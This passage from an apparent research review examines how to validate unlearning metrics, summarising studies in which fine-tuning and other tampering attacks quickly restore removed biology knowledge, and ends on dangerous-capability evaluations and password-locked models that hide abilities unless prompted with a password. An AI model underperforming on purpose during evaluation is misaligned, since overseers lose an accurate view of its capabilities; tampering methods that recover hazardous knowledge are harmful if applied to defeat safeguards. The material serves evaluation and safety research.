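A score that doubles after rounding gives $Q = 0.5$. Dorna and colleagues ran this test only on models unlearned at a low learning rate, whose small edits rounding is most likely to undo. They combined $R$ and $Q$ by a harmonic mean, which stays low if either is low, and combined the result with the AUC in the same way. These are some of the scores:

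| Metric | AUC | Lower precision ($Q$) | Relearning ($R$) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction Strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Truth Ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Membership inference (loss) | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Thirty models of each kind make 900 pairs, of which Truth Ratio orders about 855 correctly and ROUGE about 711. ROUGE does worse partly because a model can match the standard phrasing of an answer without knowing the fact in it. Truth Ratio had the highest AUC of all 12 metrics, but its lead over Extraction Strength could be chance, because an AUC near 0.95 from this many models has a standard error of about 0.03. Its relearning score, however, was only 0.43, which means that an unlearned model gained 2.3 times as much from the relearning training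 as a model that never knew the facts.

### Why a metric can pass one test and fail the other

Dorna and colleagues didn't train the sixty models to lower any metric's score. A model that has learned a fact through ordinary training gives the right answer a higher probability than wrong ones, so Truth Ratio tracks knowledge well among these models. Unlearning methods such as NPO change those probabilities directly. An edited model can therefore reach the same Truth Ratio as a model that never learned the facts, while still having the facts in its weights.

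The HIV example has the same structure. If a study recruited only untreated patients and uninfected people, the blood test would have an excellent AUC, but researchers would not learn that patients on effective drugs also test negative. Prentice's warning that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments applies too, because the AUC here describes what happens when a developer leaves data out of training, and the developer wants to use the metric after an edit.

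A more relevant test would include edited models known to have kept the facts, such as Deeb and Roger's model with birthdays left in the first half of its layers. The sixty models in OpenUnlearning include none of this kind, but thirty would be enough to calculate how well a metric separates hidden knowledge from real ignorance.

The relearning score partly fills this gap, but it has problems too. A metric that barely responds to knowledge will also barely change when that knowledge returns. The probability of a paraphrased answer has the best relearning score in the table, at 0.98, but the lowest AUC of all 12 metrics, so some of its stability may be insensitivity. Each metric was also tested only on the models it had classified as unlearned, so the scores of 0.68 and 0.43 come from different sets of models.

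### Copying activations from one model to another

An edit that changes a model's answers may leave its inner layers mostly unchanged, so a metric based on those layers might work better than one based on its answers. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) proposes a metric that uses activation patching, which copies activations from one model into another while the second model runs.

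The method needs the original model, a retrained reference and the unlearned model. All three process the same question and correct answer. At one layer $l$, the tester replaces the original model's activations with the reference's, at the positions where the model predicts the answer, and records how far the log-probability of the correct answer falls. Call this fall $\Delta^{\text{ref}}_l$. The tester then does the same with the unlearned model's activations, which gives $\Delta^{Z}_l$. If the edit erased the fact at that layer, the two falls should be about equal. If the fact is still there, the original model can recover the answer from the copied activations, and $\Delta^{Z}_l$ will be close to zero. The score for one question, which they call the Unlearning Depth Score (UDS), is

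$$\text{UDS} = \frac{\sum_l \Delta^{\text{ref}}_l \, r_l}{\sum_l \Delta^{\text{ref}}_l}, \qquad r_l = \frac{\Delta^{Z}_l}{\Delta^{\text{ref}}_l} \text{ limited to between 0 and 1},$$

over the layers where $\Delta^{\text{ref}}_l$ exceeds 0.05. It runs from 0 for intact knowledge to 1 for knowledge erased to the reference's level.

One example is a model trained to say "I don't know" to questions about the forgotten authors. The correct answer to one question was "historical fiction". At layer 13, the reference's activations lowered the log-probability by 1.30 and the unlearned model's by only 0.30, so $r_l = 0.23$. The score for the whole question was 0.21, which means most of the knowledge remained. A simpler technique, the logit lens, applies a model's output layer directly to its inner activations. It gave 0.80 for the same question, which is close to full erasure.

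Lee and colleagues think the edit changed how the activations represent the answer, so that the output layer alone could no longer decode it but the original model's remaining layers still could. This may also explain why Łucki and colleagues found so little knowledge in the inner layers of the RMU model, even though the knowledge came back after training on ten unrelated texts.

Lee and colleagues compared UDS with 19 other metrics, using sixty models whose training history was known and 150 unlearned models. UDS had an AUC of 0.971 and a relearning score of 0.900. The logit lens came second overall, with 0.927 and 0.812, followed by Extraction Strength, with 0.891 and 0.770. Truth Ratio again had a high AUC (0.947) but a poor relearning score (0.234).

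UDS's lead over Truth Ratio in AUC is too small to mean much. ROUGE scored 0.722 here and 0.79 in OpenUnlearning on the same design, which gives an idea of how much these figures vary between experiments. UDS's advantage on relearning is much larger, but Lee and colleagues calculate relearning scores differently from OpenUnlearning. Their formula lowers a metric's score if the unlearned model gains either more or less than the reference, even though unusually slow relearning is no reason to suspect hidden knowledge.

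UDS uses a retrained model as a reference and most of the other metrics don't, which may seem unfair, but having a reference clearly isn't enough by itself to improve a metric. When Lee and colleagues rescaled the membership inference scores against the same reference, the AUC of the loss-based version fell from 0.902 to 0.891.

In a further check, models that had never seen 10% of the forget set scored 0.15, and models that had never seen 50% of it scored 0.50, which is what a good measure of missing knowledge should give. Like the sixty models, though, these had been trained on less data, and none had been edited.

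The average score can hide large differences between types of question. One model trained to say "I don't know" scored 0.62 on yes/no questions but below 0.05 on every other type, including names, book titles and biographical details. Lee and colleagues suggest that "I don't know" partially denies a yes/no answer, whereas for a name it only changes what the model outputs. Their proposal that a high UDS could let developers skip relearning tests goes further than the evidence, because a score can be stable under relearning without predicting which models will start giving the forgotten answers again.

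### Models that also take images

*Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated the two kinds of test with 13 metrics on LLaVA-1.5, a language model that accepts images as well as text. Truth Ratio's pattern of scores reversed, with a mediocre AUC of 0.814 and a nearly perfect relearning score of 0.992. ROUGE-L had an AUC of 0.870 and a relearning score of 0.964. BLEU, another measure of word overlap, was the best metric overall, with scores of 0.910 and 0.988. A statistical test that compares a model's Truth Ratios with those of a retrained model had the highest AUC, 0.991, but a relearning score of only 0.727.

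The high relearning scores may partly reflect how little there was to forget. In Chen and colleagues' comparison of unlearning methods on the same benchmark, the original model correctly filled in 13.5% of the blanks about the forget set, and a model retrained without that set filled in 12.5%. Fill-in-the-blank accuracy accordingly had an AUC of only 0.626, but it scored 0.978 on relearning. A metric that barely differs between the two models is unlikely to show a large recovery.

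So a metric's performance on one benchmark poorly predicts its performance on another. A developer who wants to rely on Truth Ratio, or on a judge model that neither benchmark tested, would have to repeat the validation with its own model and forget set.

### Ten retrained models as a yardstick

*Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) directly compares the internal representations of unlearned and retrained image classifiers. In its main experiment, a network that sorts small photos into ten classes has to forget airplanes.

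They begin with a theorem that equal outputs do not imply equal internal representations. Write the classifier as $f(x) = W h(x)$, where $h(x)$ is the list of numbers that reaches the last layer and $W$ holds that layer's weights. Suppose there is some $z \neq 0$ with $Wz = 0$. Take a retrained model and add $z$ to its representation of every airplane. The outputs become

$$W\big(h(x) + z\big) = W h(x) + W z = W h(x),$$

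so nothing changes in the outputs, although the representations are now different. Such a $z$ always exists if $h(x)$ contains more numbers than there are classes. Standard versions of the network they use pass 512 numbers to the last layer, which leaves at least 502 independent directions that have no effect on the ten outputs. Even a perfect judge that saw the output for every training image could not detect a difference along them. The theorem is modest, as Yong and colleagues acknowledge. It establishes that such a mismatch can exist, and only an experiment can tell whether real unlearning methods produce one.

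Retraining gives a somewhat different model each time, so an unlearned model could look wrong just because it didn't match one retrained model. Yong and colleagues trained ten models without airplane images to see how much variation is normal. They measured similarity with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which scores how closely two models match in the images they represent as alike. A perfect match scores 1.

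They also froze each model and trained a new last layer on all ten classes, to see how well it could pick out airplanes from the existing representations. Here are the results for some of the methods:

| Model | Airplanes labelled correctly | Other classes labelled correctly | Similarity to retrained models on airplanes | Airplanes identified by a new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 98.4% | 0.580 | 98.2% |
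| Retrained | 0% | 98.7% | 0.800 | 45.1% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 99.0% | 0.517 | 46.0% |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 97.9% | 0.087 | 74.7% |
| SSD | 0% | 97.4% | 0.603 | 70.2% |
| POUR-D | 0.02% | 96.9% | 0.630 | 70.2% |

Accuracy doesn't distinguish SCRUB from a retrained model, but its similarity to the retrained models is 0.517. Another retrained model scores 0.800, and the normal range is about 0.78 to 0.84. The original model scores 0.580, so the edit moved the representations of airplanes further from where retraining would have put them. All seven methods that Yong and colleagues tested fell outside the normal range on this measure.

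The last column, however, shows that a new last layer identifies airplanes about as well from SCRUB's representations as from a retrained model's, and much better from POUR-D's, although POUR-D has the higher similarity. The two internal measures therefore give opposite rankings of how close the methods came to retraining. CKA also did badly in Lee and colleagues' validation on language models, where its AUC was only 0.648. They explain that an edit can rearrange a model's representations without removing any knowledge, so similarity to a retrained model does not measure what a model knows. The figure of 0.517 is thus good evidence that SCRUB differs from retraining, but rather weak evidence that it retains knowledge of airplanes.

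Yong and colleagues used a relearning test to check whether the internal differences are harmless. They trained each model on five pictures of airplanes and counted the epochs until it recognized 90% of airplanes in a test set. Seven of the ten retrained models reached 90%, after 44 to 48 epochs. SSD needed 25 to 35 epochs in its three runs, and POUR-D needed 15 or 16 in the two runs out of three that succeeded. At that point, both still labelled 77% to 83% of images from the other classes correctly, while the retrained models had dropped to between 36% and 58%. For these two methods, what remained after the edit made airplanes easier to relearn.

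Amnesiac and SCRUB don't fit the pattern. Of the four unlearning methods in the relearning test, Amnesiac was by far the least similar to the retrained models on airplanes, but it did not recover in any of its three runs. SCRUB reached 90% accuracy on airplanes within five epochs, but its accuracy on the other classes fell to zero, as would happen if it had begun labeling every picture an airplane. The objection therefore still holds in part, because a large internal difference does not guarantee that the capability will come back.

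Yong and colleagues treat a model outside the normal range on a similarity measure as inconsistent with retraining. A model inside the range has shown no difference on that measure, but this does not certify that it has forgotten. In terms of the four endpoints, a result outside the range is evidence that $T_{\text{ref}}$ is above zero, but it does not determine $T_{\text{train}}$.

### Related material outside the forget set

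All these tests use the forget set, or questions about it, to decide whether a model has forgotten. Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Erasure Illusion* that this is too narrow when the purpose of unlearning is copyright or safety. A developer that makes a model unlearn a novel may also expect the model to get worse at fan fiction based on it. They found that a model could score well on metrics for unlearning the novel but show no notable unlearning on the fan fiction.

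To test this more widely, Jia and colleagues wrote a program that generates related text for any forget set. It briefly trains the model on the forget set, collects passages to which the model now assigns a higher probability, and alters them to make them less similar to the original texts. The researchers then used NPO and RMU to unlearn three datasets from three language models, and applied seven common metrics to both the forget set and the related text. In 61.1% of cases, the average scores on the two differed by more than half a standard deviation. Usually, the related text appeared less thoroughly forgotten.

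Some of this gap is expected, because the unlearning methods trained on the forget set but not on the related text. A model that had never seen the novel might also predict the fan fiction fairly well from its general knowledge of fantasy writing, and the 61.1% doesn't separate that knowledge from what the model learned from the novel. The gap matters more to a safety team that wants the model to lack a body of knowledge than it does for a deletion request, because the team would care more about the related text than about the exact passages in the forget set.

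### Getting hold of a reference

Without a retrained reference, a developer may wrongly assume that the less a model appears to know, the better it has forgotten. Dorna and colleagues compared eight unlearning methods using a forgetting score that combined four metrics and ranged from 0 to 1, with higher values for less apparent knowledge. The retrained model, which had never learned the material, scored 0.31, and SimNPO, a variant of NPO, scored 0.32. Gradient difference scored 0.97, so a developer who chose the highest score would have picked the method furthest from the retrained model.

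References for small models take little computing. Yong and colleagues retrained ten classifiers in just under one hour total on a single graphics processor, and could reuse them for every method. Retraining a large language model from scratch even once may take too much computing. Yong and colleagues suggest that if the data to be removed entered only in a late round of training, the developer can go back to the earlier version of the model and repeat that round without the data. That doesn't help with knowledge from the original training, the usual source of hazardous knowledge.

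Lee and colleagues offer a partial substitute that skips the comparison with the reference. It copies only the unlearned model's activations into the original model and averages the resulting falls in log-probability. It ranked their 150 unlearned models almost exactly as the full method did, with a rank correlation of 0.994. But without the reference, no score corresponds to complete ignorance. A developer could use this version to find which of its edits removed the knowledge most thoroughly, but not to tell whether that edit left the model close to one that had never learned the material.

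## Do better scores predict more durable removal across methods?

Two edited models with nearly the same score can respond very differently to relearning, as Xiao and colleagues found with cybersecurity questions, so the score cannot fully substitute for a relearning test. A developer choosing between eight unlearning methods might still expect the best-scoring one to be the hardest to undo, allowing for some exceptions. This is a claim about trial-level surrogacy, so researchers need data on many methods to test it.

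### One edit as one trial

Schultzberg works out what trial-level surrogacy requires for software built on language models. His example is again the customer support agent whose replies a judge grades. The company wants to know whether it can release a change to the agent without first running an A/B test, a randomized experiment on real users. Its target outcome is that customers' problems stay solved for a week without human help.

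He counts each change as one trial. Change $i$ has an effect $\alpha_i$ on the judged score and an effect $\beta_i$ on the outcome, and the company needs the probability that $\beta_i$ is zero or negative given the $\alpha_i$ it measured. In unlearning, each change is an edit. The effect $\alpha_i$ is how much the edit lowers the judge's detection rate, or the accuracy on forgotten questions, and $\beta_i$ is how much it lowers what an attacker with a fixed budget can recover.

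Most validation of judges tests something else. Schultzberg separates four claims, which would look like this for unlearning:

| Level | Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The judge labels an output as a person would | Human labels for the same outputs |
| System | The score ranks different models as people would | Human ratings of many models |
| Unit | Within one edit, the score accounts for the effect on recovery | Score and recovery for the same prompts |
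| Trial | Across edits, larger effects on the score go with larger effects on recovery | Both effects for many edits |

Agreement with human labels supports only claims about a model's outputs. Suppose that eight methods all bring the detection rate to zero, people confirm every label, and relearning then restores the concept in five of the eight models. Although the judge's labels were all correct, the developer can't use its scores to identify the three methods whose removal lasted.

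The unit-level and trial-level claims are also independent of each other, which Schultzberg proves with two small constructions. One of them is

$$S = \delta_i Z + \zeta, \qquad T = \frac{c_i}{\delta_i}\, S + \nu,$$

where $\zeta$ and $\nu$ are independent noise. For each change, $\delta_i$ is 1 or 2 and $c_i$ is −1 or 1, chosen separately at random. The change affects $T$ only through $S$, so Prentice's capture condition holds exactly within every trial. The effect on $S$ is $\delta_i$, and the effect on $T$ is $(c_i/\delta_i) \times \delta_i = c_i$. Somebody who learns that a change raised the score by 2 instead of 1 still has a 50% chance of being wrong about whether it helped.

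The other construction is

$$S = \delta_i Z + \zeta, \qquad T = \delta_i Z + \nu.$$

Here the two effects are equal in every trial, so the effect on the score predicts the effect on the outcome perfectly. But the capture condition fails, because $S$ is only a noisy indicator of $Z$, and $S$ and $Z$ together predict $T$ better than $S$ alone. An unlearning method could behave like this if it lowered detection and recovery by the same amount overall but on different prompts.

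### Why the measured link can be too weak or too strong

Researchers estimate $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ from a limited number of outputs or users, and the noise in these estimates weakens the apparent link. Let $\kappa_S$ be the share of the variance in the measured effects on $S$ that comes from real differences between changes, and $\kappa_T$ the same for $T$. With many trials, the squared correlation between the measured effects approaches

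$$\kappa_S\, \kappa_T\, R^2_{\text{trial}}.$$

In Schultzberg's example, the real effects on the score have a variance of 4 and the noise has a variance of 1, so $\kappa_S = 0.8$. The two variances are equal for the outcome, so $\kappa_T = 0.5$. A true $R^2_{\text{trial}}$ of 0.6 is then observed as 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24, and a company that didn't correct for the noise might give up a useful surrogate.

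His correction subtracts the known noise variances before computing the ratio. In simulations with 200 past changes, a true value of 0.5 and as much noise as real variation, the uncorrected estimates were too low by 0.37 on average, and the corrected ones were too high by 0.03. A single corrected estimate was still typically off by about 0.17.

Pooling different kinds of change can create a link where there is none. Take two equally common classes of change, and suppose that within each class the effects on $S$ and $T$ are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1. Both effects average −3 in one class and 3 in the other. In the pooled data, each effect has a variance of 1 + 9 = 10, and their covariance is 9, so

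$$R^2_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{9^2}{10 \times 10} = 0.81.$$

The score can be used to distinguish the two classes, but not to choose between two changes in the same class. In a less extreme simulation, Schultzberg pooled a class with an $R^2_{\text{trial}}$ of 0.72 and another with 0.02, and the pooled value was 0.27. A release rule based on the pooled data was meant to keep the share of harmful releases to 5%, but the share was 10.6% in the class with the lower $R^2_{\text{trial}}$.

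Shared errors also inflate the estimated link between the two measurements. In another simulation, a correlation of 0.3 between the errors raised the estimate to 0.86 when the true value was 0.60. An unlearning experiment runs this risk if it uses the same questions to measure accuracy before and after relearning.

Selection can also distort the estimate, since companies often run A/B tests only on changes that already looked good offline, and researchers are more likely to publish an unlearning method that scores well. Schultzberg gives a case where selection makes a true $R^2_{\text{trial}}$ of 0.6 look like 1, although narrowing the range of scores might be expected to hide a real link. The real effects have a variance of 1, the noise has a variance of 0.5, and only changes with above-average measured scores enter the data. The remaining measured scores have a variance of about 0.55, so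 subtracting the noise variance leaves only about 0.05 in the denominator. The corrected value then exceeds 1, which is impossible, so the standard repair sets it to 1.

Schultzberg tried the procedure on real data from Upworthy, a website that ran randomized tests of headlines. He used 183 interventions, each replacing one headline with another for the same article. A language model rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get, from 0 to 100, and the outcome was the share of readers who clicked. With $\kappa_S = 0.93$ and $\kappa_T = 0.74$, noise would have lowered $R^2_{\text{trial}}$ by only about a third, yet the corrected value was 0.023. The score would have had to rise by 134 points for a company to release a headline on the score alone, but it can rise by at most 100.

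This is weak evidence about judges in general, because he deliberately paired a judge of clarity with a measure of engagement. Accuracy on forgotten questions is much closer to what a relearning attack tries to recover, so the link may be stronger in unlearning.

### Sixty-five models and eleven attacks

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, collected data that could show whether better scores predict more durable removal across methods. They applied eight unlearning methods to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to remove the knowledge that WMDP's biology questions test. They saved eight versions of the model during training with each method and added one published model, for a total of 65. They attacked every model in 11 ways. Five attacks changed only the prompt. The other six, which they call tampering attacks,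 changed the activations or the weights, for example by deleting some weights or training the model further on encyclopedia text or biology papers.

Tampering quickly undid most of the unlearning. For six of the eight methods, a single training step on 64 non-hazardous biology texts raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points.

Che and colleagues argue that tampering attacks are useful even to a company whose users can only type prompts. The worst result from a set of test prompts is only a lower bound on what users could get. If tampering always recovered at least as much as the best prompt, it would give a cautious upper estimate. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, also ran its own prompt attack, which it kept secret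 from the researchers who trained the models. Fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack on 60 of the 65 models.

These figures are less conclusive than they look, because the 65 models come from eight methods and one original model. Che and colleagues note that the points are not independent. If the results for versions from the same method had a correlation of 0.8, 64 models would carry about as much information as ten independent ones. Even a perfect record in eight independent trials would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with fine-tuning falling short on 31% of new methods.

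They also tested whether a few attacks can predict how well the worst prompt attack will do. They fitted linear regressions to the models from all but one unlearning method, predicted the results for the remaining method, and repeated this for each method. With four attacks as predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77 using prompt attacks alone and 0.83 with tampering attacks included. The main text gives these figures as $r$, but the appendix reports the comparison as $R^2$. Leaving out whole methods is the right test for a developer with a new method, and it closely resembles how Bujkiewicz and colleagues leave out one clinical trial at a time.

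The improvement is modest, partly because the prompt attacks already predicted one another well, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.97. Tampering results could improve predictions more for a new attack, which might resemble the existing ones less. However, when Che and colleagues used UK AISI's own biology questions, most tampering results on WMDP were only weakly predictive.

### Eight methods before and after attack

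These results support using one attack to predict another, but the developer in the opening example wanted to rely on the score before any attack. Che and colleagues also publish detailed results for one version per method, the one with the best balance between forgetting and general usefulness. These are the accuracies on the WMDP biology questions, in order of accuracy before attack:

| Method | Before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack |
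|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% |
| RMU with adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% |

If better scores predicted more durable removal, the last column would tend to rise from ELM to RMU with adversarial training. ELM trains a model to write as if it did not know the subject. It has the lowest accuracy before attack and the highest afterwards, equal to the original model's. With $S_i$ for accuracy before attack and $T_i$ for accuracy after the best tampering attack, the correlation over the eight methods is

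$$r = \frac{\sum_i (S_i - \bar S)(T_i - \bar T)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (S_i - \bar S)^2 \, \sum_i (T_i - \bar T)^2}} = \frac{-0.00342}{\sqrt{0.00579 \times 0.0836}} \approx -0.16.$$

I did this calculation myself, and Che and colleagues do not report it. All eight edits started from the same model, so correlating their effects $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ gives the same number.

TAR, which trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, is an outlier. It is the only method here that kept accuracy below 50% after tampering, but it also left the model barely able to write fluently. The model scored 0.12 on a test of longer answers, compared with 0.78 for the original, so its resistance to tampering may be a side effect of general damage. Without TAR, the correlation is about −0.30.

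The correlation across these eight methods is too uncertain to show that better scores predict *less* durable removal, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.78 to 0.62. All eight methods scored between 24% and 32% before attack, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so their scores differed little. Che and colleagues contributed to this narrow range by choosing the versions partly for their low accuracy. The accuracies after attack are also multiple-choice scores, which can overstate what a model has recovered.

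Sampling noise is unlikely to be hiding a strong link. With almost 1,300 questions, it could account for at most about a fifth of the variance in the pre-attack scores, and correcting for it would only change the correlation from −0.16 to −0.17.

Adding the original model to the eight methods as a ninth point changes the correlation to +0.27. This is the pooling problem again, because the score easily distinguishes an edited model from an unedited one, but a developer choosing between edits needs a score that distinguishes edited models from each other.

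### Predicting relearning from the weights

A measurement inside the model might rank methods better than its answers do. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, measure how sensitive a model's predictions are to each of its weights. For weight $\theta_j$ and a set of forget texts $C$, they compute

$$F_j = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{x \in C} \left(\frac{\partial L(x; \theta)}{\partial \theta_j}\right)^2,$$

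where $L$ is the model's loss in predicting the text $x$. $F_j$ is large if a small change to the weight would strongly affect how well the model predicts these texts. They then calculate how far the whole list of values moved during unlearning, as a percentage of its original size.

Researchers edited the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with 11 methods, then trained each edited model on 50 documents from the forget corpus. Models with larger internal shifts from editing tended to regain more accuracy (Spearman's $\rho$, which compares the order of two sets of values, was 0.65), so a large shift is not a sign of durable removal.

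The 0.65 combines three very different groups:

| Effect of the edit | Methods | Internal shift | Accuracy regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 3 | 0.03% to 0.08% | −0.2 to 0.6 points |
| Forgetting, with general abilities mostly intact | 5 | 6.1% to 7.6% | 5.9 to 30.2 points |
| General collapse | 3 | 2.8% to 14.2% | 0 to 1.2 points |

A model that hardly changed has nothing to regain, and a collapsed model may be too damaged to recover. A developer would choose from the middle group, where the rank correlation is −0.30 by my calculation. Five points are too few to establish a negative correlation, but they suggest that much of the 0.65 correlation comes from comparing edits that worked with edits that did nothing.

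Regained accuracy is also a poor true endpoint. In the middle group, accuracy on the biology questions ranged from 27% to 64% after unlearning, but relearning brought all five models to 69% or 70%, the same as the original, so none of the removal was durable. The models regained different amounts only because they had lost different amounts. The model edited with DPO regained the least because it had forgotten the least, so ranking the models by regained accuracy would have put it first. Accuracy after relearning, which Xiao and colleagues used, avoids this problem.

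Removal isn't always durable in collapsed models either. On a different model, Zephyr, gradient ascent reduced accuracy to chance and caused the same kind of general collapse, but the relearning attack restored about 17 points.

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, look at where in the model an edit changes the weights. Let $D$ be the list of squared changes to the weights, $\mathcal{F}$ each weight's importance for the forget data relative to the retain data, and $\mathcal{R}$ the reverse. Their score is

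$$\text{FRAG} = \cos(\mathcal{F}, D) - \cos(\mathcal{R}, D),$$

where $\cos$ measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. FRAG is high if an edit concentrates on weights that matter mainly for the forgotten material. Further training can only change a weight if the training texts activate the part of the model that feeds into it. An edit to weights that respond only to forgotten material should therefore survive training on other texts. This argument is weaker if the attacker has some of the forgotten material, so Chen and colleagues tested FRAG on that harder case.

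Their data also include a clear case in which the ordinary score failed to predict durable removal. They tested the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on the TOFU benchmark and measured Extraction Strength, which is how easily a tester can get a model to complete a forgotten answer. RMU lowered Extraction Strength to 0.054, slightly better than the 0.068 from a pruning method that Chen and colleagues designed on the same principle as FRAG. After training on a mixture of forget and retain texts, it rose to 0.755 for the RMU model and 0.147 for the pruned model. However, the pruned model was less useful in general, scoring 0.50 before relearning compared with 0.66 for the RMU model.

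Across 30 edited models, excluding collapsed ones, FRAG had a rank correlation of −0.78 with the rise in Extraction Strength, so models with higher FRAG tended to recover less. The correlation for the total distance the weights moved was only −0.36. Without the pruning method that the researchers derived from FRAG, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10, so FRAG's success doesn't depend on including that method.

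The link between FRAG scores and durability may still depend on differences between classes of method. Pruning methods had average scores between 0.4 and 3.7, while methods that adjust nearly all the weights scored below 0.01. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that FRAG ranks this second group only coarsely. The 30 models also come from just five methods, applied to two original models and three forget sets. FRAG is promising, but somebody should test it on new methods before relying on it to choose between them.

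### A study that could test the link

In a proper validation study, researchers would first define classes of method, such as training on a forget loss, pruning weights, and training from the start on filtered data. They would then estimate how well scores predict durable removal within each class, because knowing that filtering beats two loss-based methods does not help anyone choose between those two.

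They would also set a minimum level of general ability in advance. *TamperBench* (2026) found that smaller models gave less harmful answers after tampering because they were less capable, which could look like better protection. A model damaged by unlearning could appear durable for the same reason.

The study would need many independent edits. If the measured correlation were 0.7, eight edits would give a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.94, and even 30 would give one from 0.45 to 0.85. Saving more versions from the same training run adds little information, so it would be better to repeat each method on other models and forget sets, though the analysis would still have to treat those results as related. The researchers should also keep the edits that scored badly, since discarding them would recreate the selection problem.

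Blind human labels would have to cover the relearned models as well as the original and edited ones. The team running the attacks shouldn't see the scores either, or it might try harder on the models it expects to break. The researchers should use different questions for the score and the attack, so the two don't share errors.

The attack budget must specify the attacker's access, data, training steps and number of attempts, and be the same for every edit. The study should use several budgets, because an edit that survives 50 training steps may fail after 10,000. Each budget needs a baseline from a model that never learned the material, as in the relearning test of Dorna and colleagues.

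Small attacks are quick to run, unlike a clinical trial that waits years for patients to die or recover. Che and colleagues' fine-tuning attacks took between one and 50 training steps, so a developer worried about attacks of that size can run them directly instead of using a surrogate. A surrogate is more useful when the endpoint takes far more compute, such as O'Brien and colleagues' 305 million tokens of relearning. The study should therefore test both small attacks and the judge's score as surrogates for large attacks.

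The researchers would check the result by predicting each method's durability with a rule fitted to all the other methods. Ideally, they would also publish their final rule and apply it unchanged to methods that other people invent later.

Passing such checks would not guarantee that the surrogate works. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (Chen, 2026) analyzed a marketing experiment with 64,000 customers in which a surrogate-based estimate of the effect was off by 25%. The estimate's 95% confidence interval contained the right answer only 7% of the time, but a statistical check designed to reveal such problems detected one in only 11% of the samples.

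Once developers trust the score, they will probably stop running the full recovery attack on edits that pass, and new methods may improve the score without improving durability. Schultzberg simulates a similar problem in which, beyond a certain point, changes with better scores start to have worse outcomes. His release rule should have kept harmful releases below 10%, but their share rose to 31%. The simulated company still ran A/B tests on borderline changes, but these revealed the problem in only 1.7% of simulations. Testing a random 40% of the changes that had passed revealed it in 96%, usually within a few rounds of releases. The equivalent audit in unlearning would run the full recovery attack on a random share of the edits that passed.

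## When can a developer say that a model lacks a dangerous capability?

Developers also make claims about capabilities that nobody has tried to remove. Before a company releases a new model, it runs dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. If the tests find too little ability to matter, the company treats the model as safe in that respect.

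Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe the usual procedure in *Declare and Justify*. Evaluators list the ways the model could cause harm, design proxy tasks for them, and try to get the model to do the tasks. A program or a judge model often grades the attempts. If the model does well, the company takes some action, such as holding back the release. If it does badly, the company infers that the model lacks the dangerous capability.

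Companies mostly write their thresholds in words. Under one of OpenAI's two criteria, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 uses two levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model at the first level, CB-1, could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

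Somebody then has to decide which test results would amount to replacing a rare expert. For Mythos 5.2, the next version, Anthropic gave teams 16 hours to work on hard research problems with the model's help. According to the results quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of the CB-2 threshold, but complains that Anthropic has not made clear which numbers would have crossed it.

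### How a clean result can be wrong

A test result that shows no dangerous capability depends on two surrogates. The grader's verdict stands in for success at the task, and success at the task stands in for the ability to cause harm. Evaluators also have to assume that the model did as well as it could.

Suppose that a model really could help someone cause the harm. Let $p$ be the probability that such a model is able to do the proxy tasks, $e$ the probability that the evaluators draw this ability out, and $a$ the probability that the grader then recognizes it. The evaluation misses the model with probability

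$$1 - p\,e\,a.$$

If all three are 0.9, the evaluation misses 27% of dangerous models. Say that the evaluators began with a 20% suspicion that the model was dangerous, and that the evaluation never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the probability that the model is dangerous is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.27}{0.2 \times 0.27 + 0.8} \approx 6\%.$$

If $e$ is only 0.5, it is 13%. Adding more questions of the same kind hardly helps, because badly chosen tasks or a model that holds back will affect all the questions.

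### Ability that a model does not show

To measure $e$, researchers need models with known abilities that ordinary tests don't reveal. Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues built some in 2024 and called them password-locked models. They trained language models to perform like a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the full ability without it. Further training on a few good demonstrations was often enough. Reinforcement learning also often worked when they had no demonstrations and could only score the model's attempts. They warned that their methods might be unreliable without good demonstrations, which people may be unable to write if a model's hidden ability exceeds their own.

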